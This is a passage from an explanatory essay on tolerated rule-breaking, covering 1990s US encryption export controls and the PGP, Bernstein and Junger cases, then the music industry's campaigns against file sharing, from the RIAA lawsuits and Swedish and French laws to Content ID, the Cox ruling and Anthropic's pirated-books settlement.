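| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

An agency with a thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in less than a day. It still could not come close to trying every 128-bit key, the length PGP used to encrypt the text of messages.

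These lengths apply to ciphers in which both sides share one secret key. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret. An attacker can break RSA, a common public-key method, by factoring a very large number. Factoring is much faster than trying every key, so a 512-bit RSA key is weak despite its length.

The US government controlled encryption exports because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit decision on the controls, includes a declaration by William Lowell, a State Department official. He argued that if encryption products spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily deny the United States information vital to its security. Foreign armed forces had long used encryption to hide their communications, and terrorists and drug smugglers could do the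 same. The government therefore put encryption software on the US Munitions List, which consists mostly of weapons, and the State Department decided who could export it. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, says in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that licences were hard to get for any technique the government could not easily break.

### Companies and hobbyists

A company that sold software abroad was easy to control because it had an address, shipped products under its own name, and would need the regulator's approval again for its next release. Companies usually got mass-market software approved by shortening the keys. When the Commerce Department later relaxed the rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) described 40-bit and 56-bit mass-market products as already cleared. Web software came with similar "export" options, including 512-bit RSA.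 According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), officials considered 512-bit RSA strong enough for everyday use, but the US government could break it.

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, reported that software vendors felt "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators". The vendors said this gave them a considerable incentive to keep any dissatisfaction to themselves.

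The same rules applied to people who gave their software away. On 10 September 1994 James Demberger of Florida posted a small encryption program he had written to an internet newsgroup and declared it public domain. Demberger later told a court that the State Department wrote to him 12 days afterwards, calling the posting "a violation" and inviting him to submit mitigating information. He replied that the underlying methods had long been public and that he was not in the arms business. The department answered that he had created a defence article and exported it, and that charging nothing did not exempt him. In February 1995 it warned that it would refer any further violations for criminal and civil action.

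The controls also reached software that could not encrypt anything. Brian Behlendorf, a developer of the free Apache web server, described in another court declaration how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had classed Apache as controlled encryption software. Apache had no encryption capabilities, according to a summary in the EFF's *Bernstein v. US Dept. of State* archive. (The EFF, or Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns for civil liberties online.)

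### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Zimmermann rushed to release PGP in June 1991. A Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution calling on makers of communications equipment to give the government access to the plain text of messages, and he feared that strong encryption would soon become illegal. He gave the program away so that it would spread widely before anyone could suppress it. The Senate dropped the resolution soon afterwards, but by then people around the world were copying PGP.

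*Cryptic Controversy* (Stay, 1997) reports that a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, opened a criminal investigation in 1993. The Customs Service suspected that Zimmermann had broken the export rules when PGP left the country. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, Zimmermann says that customs officers detained him at Dulles airport in November 1994 as he returned from a speaking tour, and questioned him without a lawyer though he repeatedly asked for one.

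The case against Zimmermann had two weaknesses. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, as the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. It was also unclear whether posting a program on an American computer was an export. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that an indictment would be the government's first attempt to establish that it was. If convicted, Zimmermann faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

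On 11 January 1996, Michael Yamaguchi, the US Attorney for Northern California, closed the investigation into the June 1991 posting of PGP. He declined to prosecute "any individuals" and refused to give reasons (U.S. Attorney's Office, *US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release*, 1996). William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." The journalist Declan McCullagh discussed the remark that week on a mailing list for cryptography activists (*Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, 1996). Garfinkel, a critic, told AP (1996) that the government wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but still wanted everyone to be scared.

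### How far "tolerance" fits

Apparently nobody was ever charged for publishing free encryption software. Dubois knew of no earlier case, and the 1996 announcement covered whoever had uploaded PGP. Six months later, lawyers challenging the controls filed declarations from many programmers and academics, several of whom described threats, the Zimmermann investigation or self-censorship. If the lawyers had found a prosecution, they would presumably have given it prominence. Prosecutors then had only four more years to bring a case before the government made most such publication legal.

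Tolerated noncompliance fairly describes how officials treated people who simply passed on copies of PGP. Officials knew that copies were circulating worldwide and did nothing about most of them. The term fits less well for people who wrote encryption software. Zimmermann spent three years under investigation, and Demberger received a threat within two weeks for a prototype that few people can have used. Hal Finney helped write PGP 2.0, but Zimmermann left his name out of the 1994 preface because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, swore that the rules had made him censor his own publications.

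Like the FAA with its letters to drone operators, the State Department relied on warnings to make a doubtful rule effective. The FAA could have stopped a drone operator's flights by catching the operator, but a single successful export of software was enough to defeat the rule, because people abroad could copy the program as often as they liked. Suppose 100 American programmers each have a strong encryption program, and fear gives each a 95 percent chance of not posting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody posts it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Threats may have silenced most of the programmers they reached, but they were never likely to keep the software inside the country.

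### Exporting PGP as a book

Zimmermann also found a way to test the rule openly. In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP, the program's text as programmers write it, as a $55 book. Anyone could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. He expected officials to find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book available in libraries.

In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the controls did not cover the book. It later wrote again, saying it would publish unless the department replied within ten days. It still had no answer when Zimmermann made his declaration in 1996. Zimmermann had heard informally that the State Department, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree. Officials had already cleared another book of encryption code, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*. But when the engineer Phil Karn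 asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, the government classed the disk as a defence article.

The book of PGP source code left the United States without a ruling on whether its export was legal. Its foreword warned that exporting it might be illegal, but international distributors seemed to take no notice, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995). Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was writing about how to rebuild PGP by scanning the book's pages.

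Activists did the same on a larger scale in 1997. They bought a new edition of the code, which filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway for scanning. Ståle Schumacher, who ran the international PGP website, told The Irish Times, in *Publish and be scanned*, that this was "perfectly legal" and that Zimmermann and his company, PGP Inc., had no part in it. The company had nonetheless prepared the book with export in mind. Gene Hoffman, one of its managers at the time, recalled in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he worked out the plan with the company's lawyers. They printed the code in a typeface designed for scanners, reasoning that nobody could treat exporting a book as a violation.

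By then the written rules exempted printed code, although the government reserved the right to restrict printouts that were easy to scan. The Norwegian project was therefore probably lawful avoidance, unlike the unlicensed copying of PGP in 1991. It also made the control look arbitrary, since people could legally export code on paper but not the same code on disk.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output that nobody can practically reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of any such function. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and the department replied that he needed one for the source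 code, for instructions in English and for his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued.

Bernstein filed his suit in February 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). She reached the same conclusion in 1997 about new Commerce Department rules. A Ninth Circuit panel affirmed her decision two to one on 6 May 1999.

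The panel compared source code to a mathematician's equations, since cryptographers used it to explain their ideas precisely to one another. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer directly. The majority answered that people write source code to be read as well as run, and that it did not lose its protection as speech because it also had a practical function. The majority rejected the licensing scheme because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

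Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He considered encryption code more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain it want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading the code. He thought Bernstein could still argue that the rules violated his own rights, but could not have the rules struck down for everyone.

The majority described its holding as narrow. It did not treat all software as expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. This leaves room to dispute later claims that AI model weights are speech. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration told exporters in its *BXA Statement on Encryption Case* that the controls still applied, including to source code.

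The ruling lasted only until September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government's lawyers answered in 2002 that an emailed notice had replaced the general licence requirement, which made this "a very different case". In 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

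Junger's case lasted longer as a precedent. He wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed licences. It also said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the electronic version. A trial judge ruled against him, but on 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

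The court did not decide whether the controls were lawful, however. The judges said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, and that a court weighing the two should consider what the code does. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the relaxed rules. Two appeals courts had called source code speech, but neither left a binding decision that the government could not require a licence for it.

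### From a licence to an email

The government retreated in stages, and the first stage did little for people who published free software. In late 1996, President Bill Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect on 30 December. The new rules no longer classed encryption software as a weapon, but they counted posting it on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to prevent foreign access. They also excluded it from the exemption for other publicly available software.

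The White House announced a much larger change on 16 September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit. The change took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export products with keys of any length to businesses and individuals almost everywhere, usually after a one-time technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. USIA (2000), a government news service, explained that foreign employees of American computer companies could work on encryption in the United States without an export licence. Exports to seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, remained banned.

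The court cases probably influenced the timing, but the government also had commercial reasons. Its announcement mentioned privacy and electronic commerce, and the rule made special provision for "open source" development, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and improve. Under that provision, someone who wanted to publish encryption source code followed these steps:

1. The author checked that the code was publicly available and that nobody had to agree to pay a fee or royalty for selling products made with it. (A parallel provision allowed public code with such fees on similar terms.)
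2. By the time of posting, the author emailed the Commerce Department the web address or sent it a copy. There was no review, and the author did not have to wait for a reply.
3. The author then posted the code and did not have to check who downloaded it. If someone in an embargoed country did so, the posting alone would not count as knowledge of a banned export.
4. People who later used the code did not have to send another notice, and foreign products made with it needed no review. Knowingly sending the code to an embargoed country was still illegal.

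The department estimated that a notice would take five minutes. In return for giving up control, the government learned where the code was, which could help analysts study it.

Later rules relaxed the controls further. In June 2002 the government let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits without a licence once the products had passed a 30-day review. Most foreign products containing such encryption were also exempt if controlled American content made up no more than 25 percent of them, according to the Federal Register (2002). By 2009 the exception for public source code also covered the matching object code if that was public too, according to instructions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the new name of the Commerce Department's export office.

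In 2016 BIS stopped treating public source code as a licensed export with an exception, and placed it outside the export regulations once the author had sent a notice. Since March 2021, most authors have not had to send one. The current regulation, BIS's *Encryption items*, requires a notice only for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that are proprietary or unpublished. An author today therefore asks whether the code is publicly available and whether it uses standard, published cryptography, as the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains. If the answer to both is yes, the author can simply post it. An author who uses a non-standard method must email BIS and a second government contact, and must write again if the code moves to a new address. (Authors who send copies instead of an address must send new ones whenever they change the encryption.)

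The exception covers the code itself and does not automatically extend to products built with it. According to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, a company that puts public encryption code into its own product has created a new item and must assess that item separately.

### Weak ciphers in 2015

Fifteen years after the liberalisation, many web servers still accepted the weak ciphers that companies had built to satisfy the old rules. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited them. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, as well as the FBI's page for public tips, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week (2015)*. Operators then switched off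 the old ciphers, and the share of trusted sites at risk soon fell to 6.5 percent.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May and also relied on export-grade encryption. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that 8.4 percent of the top million domains and 3.4 percent of browser-trusted sites were initially vulnerable. They also scanned mail servers and found that 14.8 percent of those offering encryption through the standard protocol for sending email were at risk.

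These figures count exposed servers, not attacked connections. Software bugs and operators who left old options switched on were also partly to blame. But the weak ciphers existed because companies had obeyed the export rules. PGP, which had spread in defiance of those rules, used strong encryption from early on and did not contribute to this problem.

### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

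The main evidence that the controls failed is the spread of PGP. In 1996, Zimmermann called it the worldwide standard for encrypting email and said that human rights groups used it to protect witnesses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. He had an interest in its success, but if activists in those places could get it, so could the spies and terrorists the government worried about. He also thought the investigation had increased PGP's popularity by making it seem "forbidden".

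Others see the controls as a delaying action that mostly worked. The Ninth Circuit described the government's interest as "halting or slowing" the spread of secure encryption, and slowing it is much easier than halting it. Most people use the encryption that comes with their software, and until 2000 the rules kept encryption weak in much of what American companies sold abroad. Before then, the government also made exceptions for banks, health care and online shops, where weak encryption would have done the most obvious damage. That suggests officials knew the policy did harm and were trying to limit it.

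The delay argument is stronger for ordinary internet traffic than for the targets Lowell named, who had good reason to seek out PGP. It probably also attributes too much of the delay to the controls, since PGP was hard for beginners to use and most people still did not encrypt their email after the rules had changed. Judging whether the delay was worth it would require knowing what American agencies read because of it, and they have little reason to disclose that. Officials in the 1990s also cannot have knowingly accepted all the harm the controls did, because nobody discovered part of it until 2015.

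## Did suing users stop file sharing, and what came after?

Between 2003 and 2008 the American record industry sued or threatened to sue at least 30,000 people for sharing music online. Some users cut back, but the music stayed easy to find. New laws in Sweden and France raised legal music sales, though in Sweden the effect lasted only about six months. Copyright owners also pursued the companies whose software and websites people used for copying. They closed some, made deals with others, and learned to ignore or profit from much of the copying that continued.

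### Why the record companies had to do the enforcing

Before the internet, a record company could protect its music by watching a fairly small number of businesses. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (Sag, 2017) describes how publishers, broadcasters and distributors acted as gatekeepers, rejecting doubtful material because they might be liable for it. On a peer-to-peer network, users copy files directly from one another's computers. Someone who downloads a song usually offers it to others straight away, so most users are also distributors.

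Copyright owners enforce their rights mainly through private lawsuits. American prosecutors can bring criminal charges for some infringement, but they left ordinary file sharers alone, so the record companies had to find the infringers and pay the lawyers themselves. They had a strong motive to sue. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* that global revenue from recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010. Nearly all the academic studies they reviewed found that piracy reduced sales.

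Copyright owners had previously avoided suing consumers. When film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, they first named individual viewers as defendants, then dropped them. The lawyer Robert Schwartz, writing in Techdirt's *The Demise Of Copyright Toleration*, gives two reasons: the studios might have lost and set a bad precedent, and they did not want to offend their customers.

The record industry also started by suing companies. Napster, which launched in 1999, kept a central index of the songs on users' computers. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable for its users' infringement because it knew about the copying and could block it, and the service shut down that year. Newer networks such as Kazaa had no central index, and their makers argued that they could not control what people did with the software. In April 2003 a federal trial judge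 accepted this argument from Grokster and the company behind a similar program, Morpheus. Two months later the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, announced that it would sue users.

### The campaign against individuals

The record companies filed their first 261 suits in September 2003. Their investigators searched the networks for people offering many songs and noted their internet addresses, but only an internet provider could match an address to a customer. As Seltzer describes in *Safe Harbors and Chilling Effects*, the industry at first got names through a special subpoena under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A court clerk could issue one without a lawsuit. In December 2003 an appeals court ruled that these subpoenas did not cover providers that merely carried their customers' traffic. The companies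 then sued unnamed defendants, identified them with ordinary subpoenas and offered to settle, typically for $3,000 to $5,000.

Most people sued settled, because a lawyer would have cost more and losing could ruin them. US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages without proving a loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement.

Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota was the first defendant to take her case to a jury. Three juries considering the same 24 songs awarded the record companies $222,000, then $1.92 million, then $1.5 million. *Frozen, FanFic, and a Flexible Approach for Fair Use* (2016) puts these at $9,250, $80,000 and $62,500 per song, at a time when a legal download cost about a dollar. In 2012 an appeals court set the award at $222,000. Another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston, to pay $675,000 for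 30 songs. The trial judge called the award unconstitutionally excessive, but an appeals court reinstated it, reasoning that Congress would have said so expressly if it had wanted to treat non-commercial infringers differently.

Such verdicts made news but barely changed the average risk. If 20 million Americans shared music over those five years and the industry pursued 30,000 of them, the chance of a claim was 0.15 percent. At $4,000 per settlement, the expected cost was $6, less than the price of one album. By Becker's condition, most people still gained by sharing. The industry concentrated on people who offered many songs, so the risk was higher for heavy uploaders and lower for everyone else.

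### What the threats did to sharing

Some users reacted before the industry had sued anyone. Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that in the week ending 6 July 2003, Morpheus had 231,000 visitors, down 15 percent from the week before, and iMesh had 214,000, down 16 percent. But that week included the Independence Day holiday, so some of the missing visitors may have been away from their computers.

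Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 Kazaa users during 2003 and 2004. They selected equal numbers for each genre of music from 6,000 of the network's most active users, and recorded what these people shared without contacting them. Users shared less at first, and those who offered many files reacted differently from those who offered few. Even so, a wide selection of music remained available. The researchers concluded that the industry might do better trying new business strategies than suing potential customers.

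The lawsuits could reduce sharing without making songs scarce, because a downloader needs only one source. If 1,000 people offer a song and 90 percent stop, the other 100 can still supply everyone who wants it. The State Department had the same problem with encryption, because silencing most programmers could not keep the software inside the country.

According to *Lesson Spurned?*, a study of how downloaders reacted to the lawsuits, the industry's main aim was to teach the public that sharing was illegal and to deter the mass of users, rather than to stop the people it sued. The few earlier studies suggested that most downloaders saw little wrong with what they did. In *Copyright Backlash* (2011), Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste argued from survey and experimental evidence that severe enforcement can harden file sharers' opposition to copyright.

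People who resent a rule may still obey it when they expect to be caught, so studying their attitudes is not enough. Sweden and France provide better evidence of behaviour, because each country changed its law for everyone at once and researchers could compare it with its neighbours.

### Sweden's six months

On 1 April 2009 Sweden implemented a European directive that let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify suspected file sharers. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had not made the change. During the first six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent relative to the other two countries. Both effects almost disappeared after that. Adermon and Liang attribute this to weak enforcement.

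An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found that sales of physical music rose by 27 percent and digital music by 48 percent, but found no significant change in sales of cinema tickets or DVDs. Pirated songs therefore seem to have replaced purchases much more often than pirated films did.

Total traffic is a rough measure of piracy because it also includes legal use. The new law's effect is also hard to isolate by timing. On 17 April 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men involved in The Pirate Bay, a famous file-sharing site, and the publicity may have frightened some Swedes as much as the law did. Whatever caused the initial fear, it faded when few people saw anyone punished. This fits Kleiman's warning about bluffing, that people who test a threat and go unpunished will discount it.

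### France's warning letters

France tried a system of graduated warnings, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it. When a copyright owner reported an internet account, the agency sent the account holder an email. If it received a second report, it sent a registered letter. After a third report within a year, it could refer the case to a criminal court, where the penalties included suspending the account for up to a month.

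Danaher and his co-authors measured the effect on iTunes sales for the four largest record companies from July 2008 to May 2011. They compared France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using an equation that in simplified form reads:

ln(*sales*) = *country* + β₁ × *after* + β₂ × (*after* × *France*)

The variable *after* equals 1 for weeks after 30 March 2009 and 0 for earlier ones, and *France* equals 1 for French sales only. β₁ measures the change that all the countries shared, and β₂ measures any extra change in France. For songs, β₂ was 0.203. Since the equation uses logarithms, French song sales were *e*^0.203, or about 1.225, times what they would otherwise have been, an increase of 22.5 percent. Album sales rose by about 25 percent.

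With only one country under the new law, chance could easily produce a gap like this. Danaher and colleagues therefore reran the calculation five times, pretending each time that a different comparison country had passed the law. The French result stood out from the other five (*p* = 0.031). They also expected a larger effect on genres that people pirated more, and estimated increases of 30 percent for rap and hip hop and 7 percent for a group that included classical, folk and jazz. By the same test, neither increase differed reliably from zero, so the genre estimates give their explanation only limited support.

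French sales pulled ahead in March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and many people began searching for "HADOPI" on Google. The law took effect only in October, after the Constitutional Council rejected its main part and parliament added judicial review. The agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and by May 2011 it had penalised nobody. People apparently responded to publicity about a threat, perhaps because many thought the law was already in force. The agency later also ran an education campaign, and the study could not separate its effect from that of the warnings.

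TorrentFreak (2012), a news site about file sharing, objected that French sales had risen faster before March 2009 than in the two years afterwards. This objection is weak because sales in the other countries were rising too, and before March 2009 the French trend was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. A better reason for caution is that digital sales made up about a fifth of French music sales in 2011. Even if all of them had gone through iTunes, the extra purchases would have added only about 4 percent to total French music sales. The record companies also supplied the data, and their international trade body paid Danaher for time spent presenting the results.

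The effect in France lasted at least two years. The gap between France and the other countries seemed to narrow towards the end, but not by enough to rule out chance. The data end before it was clear whether the threat of suspension was real. Danaher, Smith and Telang later complained that people were reading more into their findings than they had intended, and stressed that they had asked only whether the law raised iTunes sales. In 2013 the French government abolished suspension as a penalty.

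Fear of punishment can move people towards legal music, as it did in Sweden and France, at least when they have somewhere to buy it. But neither country's experience shows that a government can sustain the effect without punishing people regularly. Swedish users learned within months that the risk was small, and the French agency's warnings may have worked longer partly because they kept arriving.

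### Grokster and the turn to licensing

While the RIAA was suing users, its case against Grokster reached the Supreme Court. The main precedent was the Betamax case of 1984, in which the Court held that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying because its video recorder was capable of substantial non-infringing uses. Grokster's software could also share files legally, and the appeals court thought this protected the company unless it knew of specific infringements while it could still prevent them. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the appeals court had misread the precedent, and that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for its users' infringement even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster, which had courted former Napster users and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, closed that November.

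Wu (2005), in *The Copyright Paradox*, thought the decision was a clever compromise but a poor model, because it punished a company for bad intentions and avoided the economic question of whether the technology did more good than harm. Wu explains that in the 20th century Congress had often ended such fights with compulsory licences, which let a new industry use copyrighted works if it paid the owners a sum set by law. After Betamax, courts took over many of these disputes, and they mostly had to choose between allowing a technology and condemning it.

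In music, the companies eventually negotiated the compromise themselves. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 and sold songs under licence from the record companies, and Spotify launched its streaming service in 2008. Listeners could now get most music cheaply without searching through unreliable files. The licensed services grew during the same years as the lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline of file-sharing networks. But the licensed services kept growing after the industry stopped bringing new mass suits against users at the end of 2008.

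### Safe harbours and Content ID

Websites that host other people's uploads had a legal advantage over Grokster. The DMCA's safe harbours protect internet companies from liability for their users' infringement if the companies meet certain conditions. A host must remove material promptly when the copyright owner sends a proper notice. If the user sends a counter-notice, the host restores the material unless the owner goes to court. Wu, in an article quoted in Mises Wire's *The “tolerated use” of copyrighted works*, traces this protection to telephone companies that lobbied to protect their own networks years before YouTube existed.

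Under this system, people publish first and owners object afterwards. Sag gives the example of a user who posted a karaoke version of a Taylor Swift song in 2014. The video infringed copyright, but YouTube had no reason to check it, and the user risked little more than its removal, since owners have rarely sued individual YouTubers. The system does more harm to lawful material. In 2008 YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign videos after copyright claims, although the campaign had a strong argument that its short clips were fair use, meaning copying that the law permits without the owner's consent. The campaign had to wait ten days to get the videos back. Most users never send a counter-notice, so the material a host removes usually stays down.

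Sending a notice for every copy is slow, and users can upload the same clip again. YouTube therefore introduced Content ID in 2007, a system that finds copies automatically:

1. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or video and chooses what should happen when someone uploads a match.
2. YouTube turns the reference copy into a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with it.
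3. When it finds a match, YouTube follows the owner's instruction. It can block the upload, leave it online and report its audience figures to the owner, or run advertisements and give the owner a share of the money.
4. The uploader can dispute the claim, for instance by arguing that the clip is fair use. The owner can then drop the claim or insist on it, and if the uploader appeals, an owner who still objects has to send a formal takedown notice.

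The third choice made tolerance profitable, because an owner could leave a fan's video online and earn money from it without negotiating with the fan or suing anyone. The law did not require such arrangements, which companies negotiated privately with the safe harbours in the background. Sag calls them "DMCA-plus" agreements and argues that they now affect what people can post more than copyright law itself does. They spare owners the cost of enforcement, but the software cannot reliably recognise fair use, and people outside these companies have little say in how it works.

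### Wu's tolerated use

Content ID let copyright owners earn money from unauthorized clips, which some had already begun to tolerate informally. In 2006 and 2007, media companies were arguing internally about whether clips on YouTube were theft or free advertising. Wu's *Tolerated Use* (Slate, 2007) describes how the comic rock band Guyz Nite made a video from scenes in the *Die Hard* films. Lawyers at 20th Century Fox had YouTube remove it, but Fox's marketing department then offered to pay the band to put it back, and the studio invited the band to the premiere of the next film. NBC first demanded that YouTube take down its clips but later supplied some itself. Viacom instead sued YouTube for more than $1 billion.

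In *Tolerated Use*, Wu (2008) calls the result an "opt-in" system. The law requires people to get permission before they use a protected work, but in practice they use it first and the owner decides afterwards whether to object. This suits owners because they can wait to see which uses hurt them. Wu was describing harmless or useful copying, and noted that media companies still did not tolerate piracy on a scale that threatened their business.

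The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asked Wu why anyone should accept such a system, and suggested that if fan art does no harm, the law should openly permit it. Wu conceded that the system was hard to defend, and blamed politics. A few large media companies can organise to lobby Congress, while millions of fans cannot, so the statute forbids far more than even the companies want to enforce.

Fans of *Harry Potter* had good reason to share Lessig's worry. In 2001 lawyers for Warner Bros. sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran fan sites. By 2007 the fans were still doing much the same thing, but the company's attitude had changed. It was inviting the organiser of one leading site to premieres, though it still ordered erotic fan sites to close. The organiser told Wu that her site operated "at the grace of" the author and the studio.

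Wu's remedy was the "no action policy". A copyright owner would state publicly what people may do with a work without asking, and promise not to sue anyone who stayed within those terms. It is a private counterpart to an agency's non-enforcement policy. *Fansubs and Market Access of Foreign Audiovisual Products in China* contrasts it with Creative Commons licences, which are standard public licences that an owner cannot revoke. A film company may not want to give up rights in a valuable title permanently, but may be willing to promise leniency that it can later withdraw.

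He adapts the idea to fans who translate foreign films and programmes into Chinese. While a work is not officially available in China, its owner could let fans distribute it with their subtitles for a fixed period. Different terms would apply once the work reached the Chinese market. Translators would then at least know when their protection was due to end.

A no-action policy binds only the owner who issues it, so it is less useful for work that combines material from several owners. One YouTube user set images from *Star Wars* to a rewritten version of Adele's song "Hello", and more than 8.5 million people watched it, according to *Frozen, FanFic, and a Flexible Approach for Fair Use*. Even a generous policy from Disney would not have stopped the song's owners from objecting.

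### Internet providers after Cox

Record companies also tried to make internet providers act against customers who shared files. In 2018 they sued Cox Communications, an American provider, saying that it had ignored more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who downloaded over 10,000 songs. A Cox manager responsible for piracy compliance had told staff to "F the DMCA", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts the record companies' argument that Cox kept repeat infringers for their fees while cutting off people who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out part of the verdict in 2024 and ordered a new trial on damages, which could have reached $1.5 billion.

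On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can show this by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately that providers should still face liability on other grounds, including materially contributing to infringement.

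The decision makes it much harder for copyright owners to enforce their rights through internet providers. To qualify for a safe harbour, a provider must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not rely on the safe harbour because it had not properly carried out its policy. If providers are rarely liable anyway, they need that protection less and have less reason to disconnect anyone. Copyright owners can still sue users and services like Grokster.

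### BitTorrent suits and Anthropic's pirated books

Some copyright owners never stopped suing users. BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from many others at once, reveals the internet addresses of the people sharing the file. Strike 3 Holdings, a company that owns adult films, has used these addresses to file thousands of American lawsuits a year. It sues an unnamed defendant, asks the court for permission to subpoena the internet provider for the subscriber's name, and commonly settles once it has the name. Defendants have an extra reason to pay because they do not want a public record linking them to pornography.

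Critics call companies that sue mainly to collect settlements "copyright trolls". Schwartz, a Techdirt contributor, warned in 2018 that they were reducing the tolerance that copyright depends on. A film studio weighs each lawsuit against its audience's goodwill, but a company that makes its money from settlements has no such reason to hold back. Schwartz also reported that these companies and their lawyers had begun making deals with individual photographers and cartoonists. At least one had signed major music publishers as clients and had moved from harassing school bands and choirs to threatening symphony orchestras over arrangements that the music industry had long tolerated. Even after years of tolerance, users may not be safe if the copyright owner hands enforcement to such a company.

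Large downloaders may be wrong to expect that they will be left alone. Book publishers have mostly pursued the websites that offer pirated books, not individual readers. But a group of authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024 after it downloaded millions of books from such websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies. The company agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

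The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, so Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each, a third of what Thomas-Rasset owed per song. With that many works, statutory damages would have come to $360 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 each, and $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Suing half a million readers over one book each would have cost the authors far more than they could recover, but here a single company had copied all the books and could afford to pay.

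## What kinds of law and norms follow a period of tolerance?

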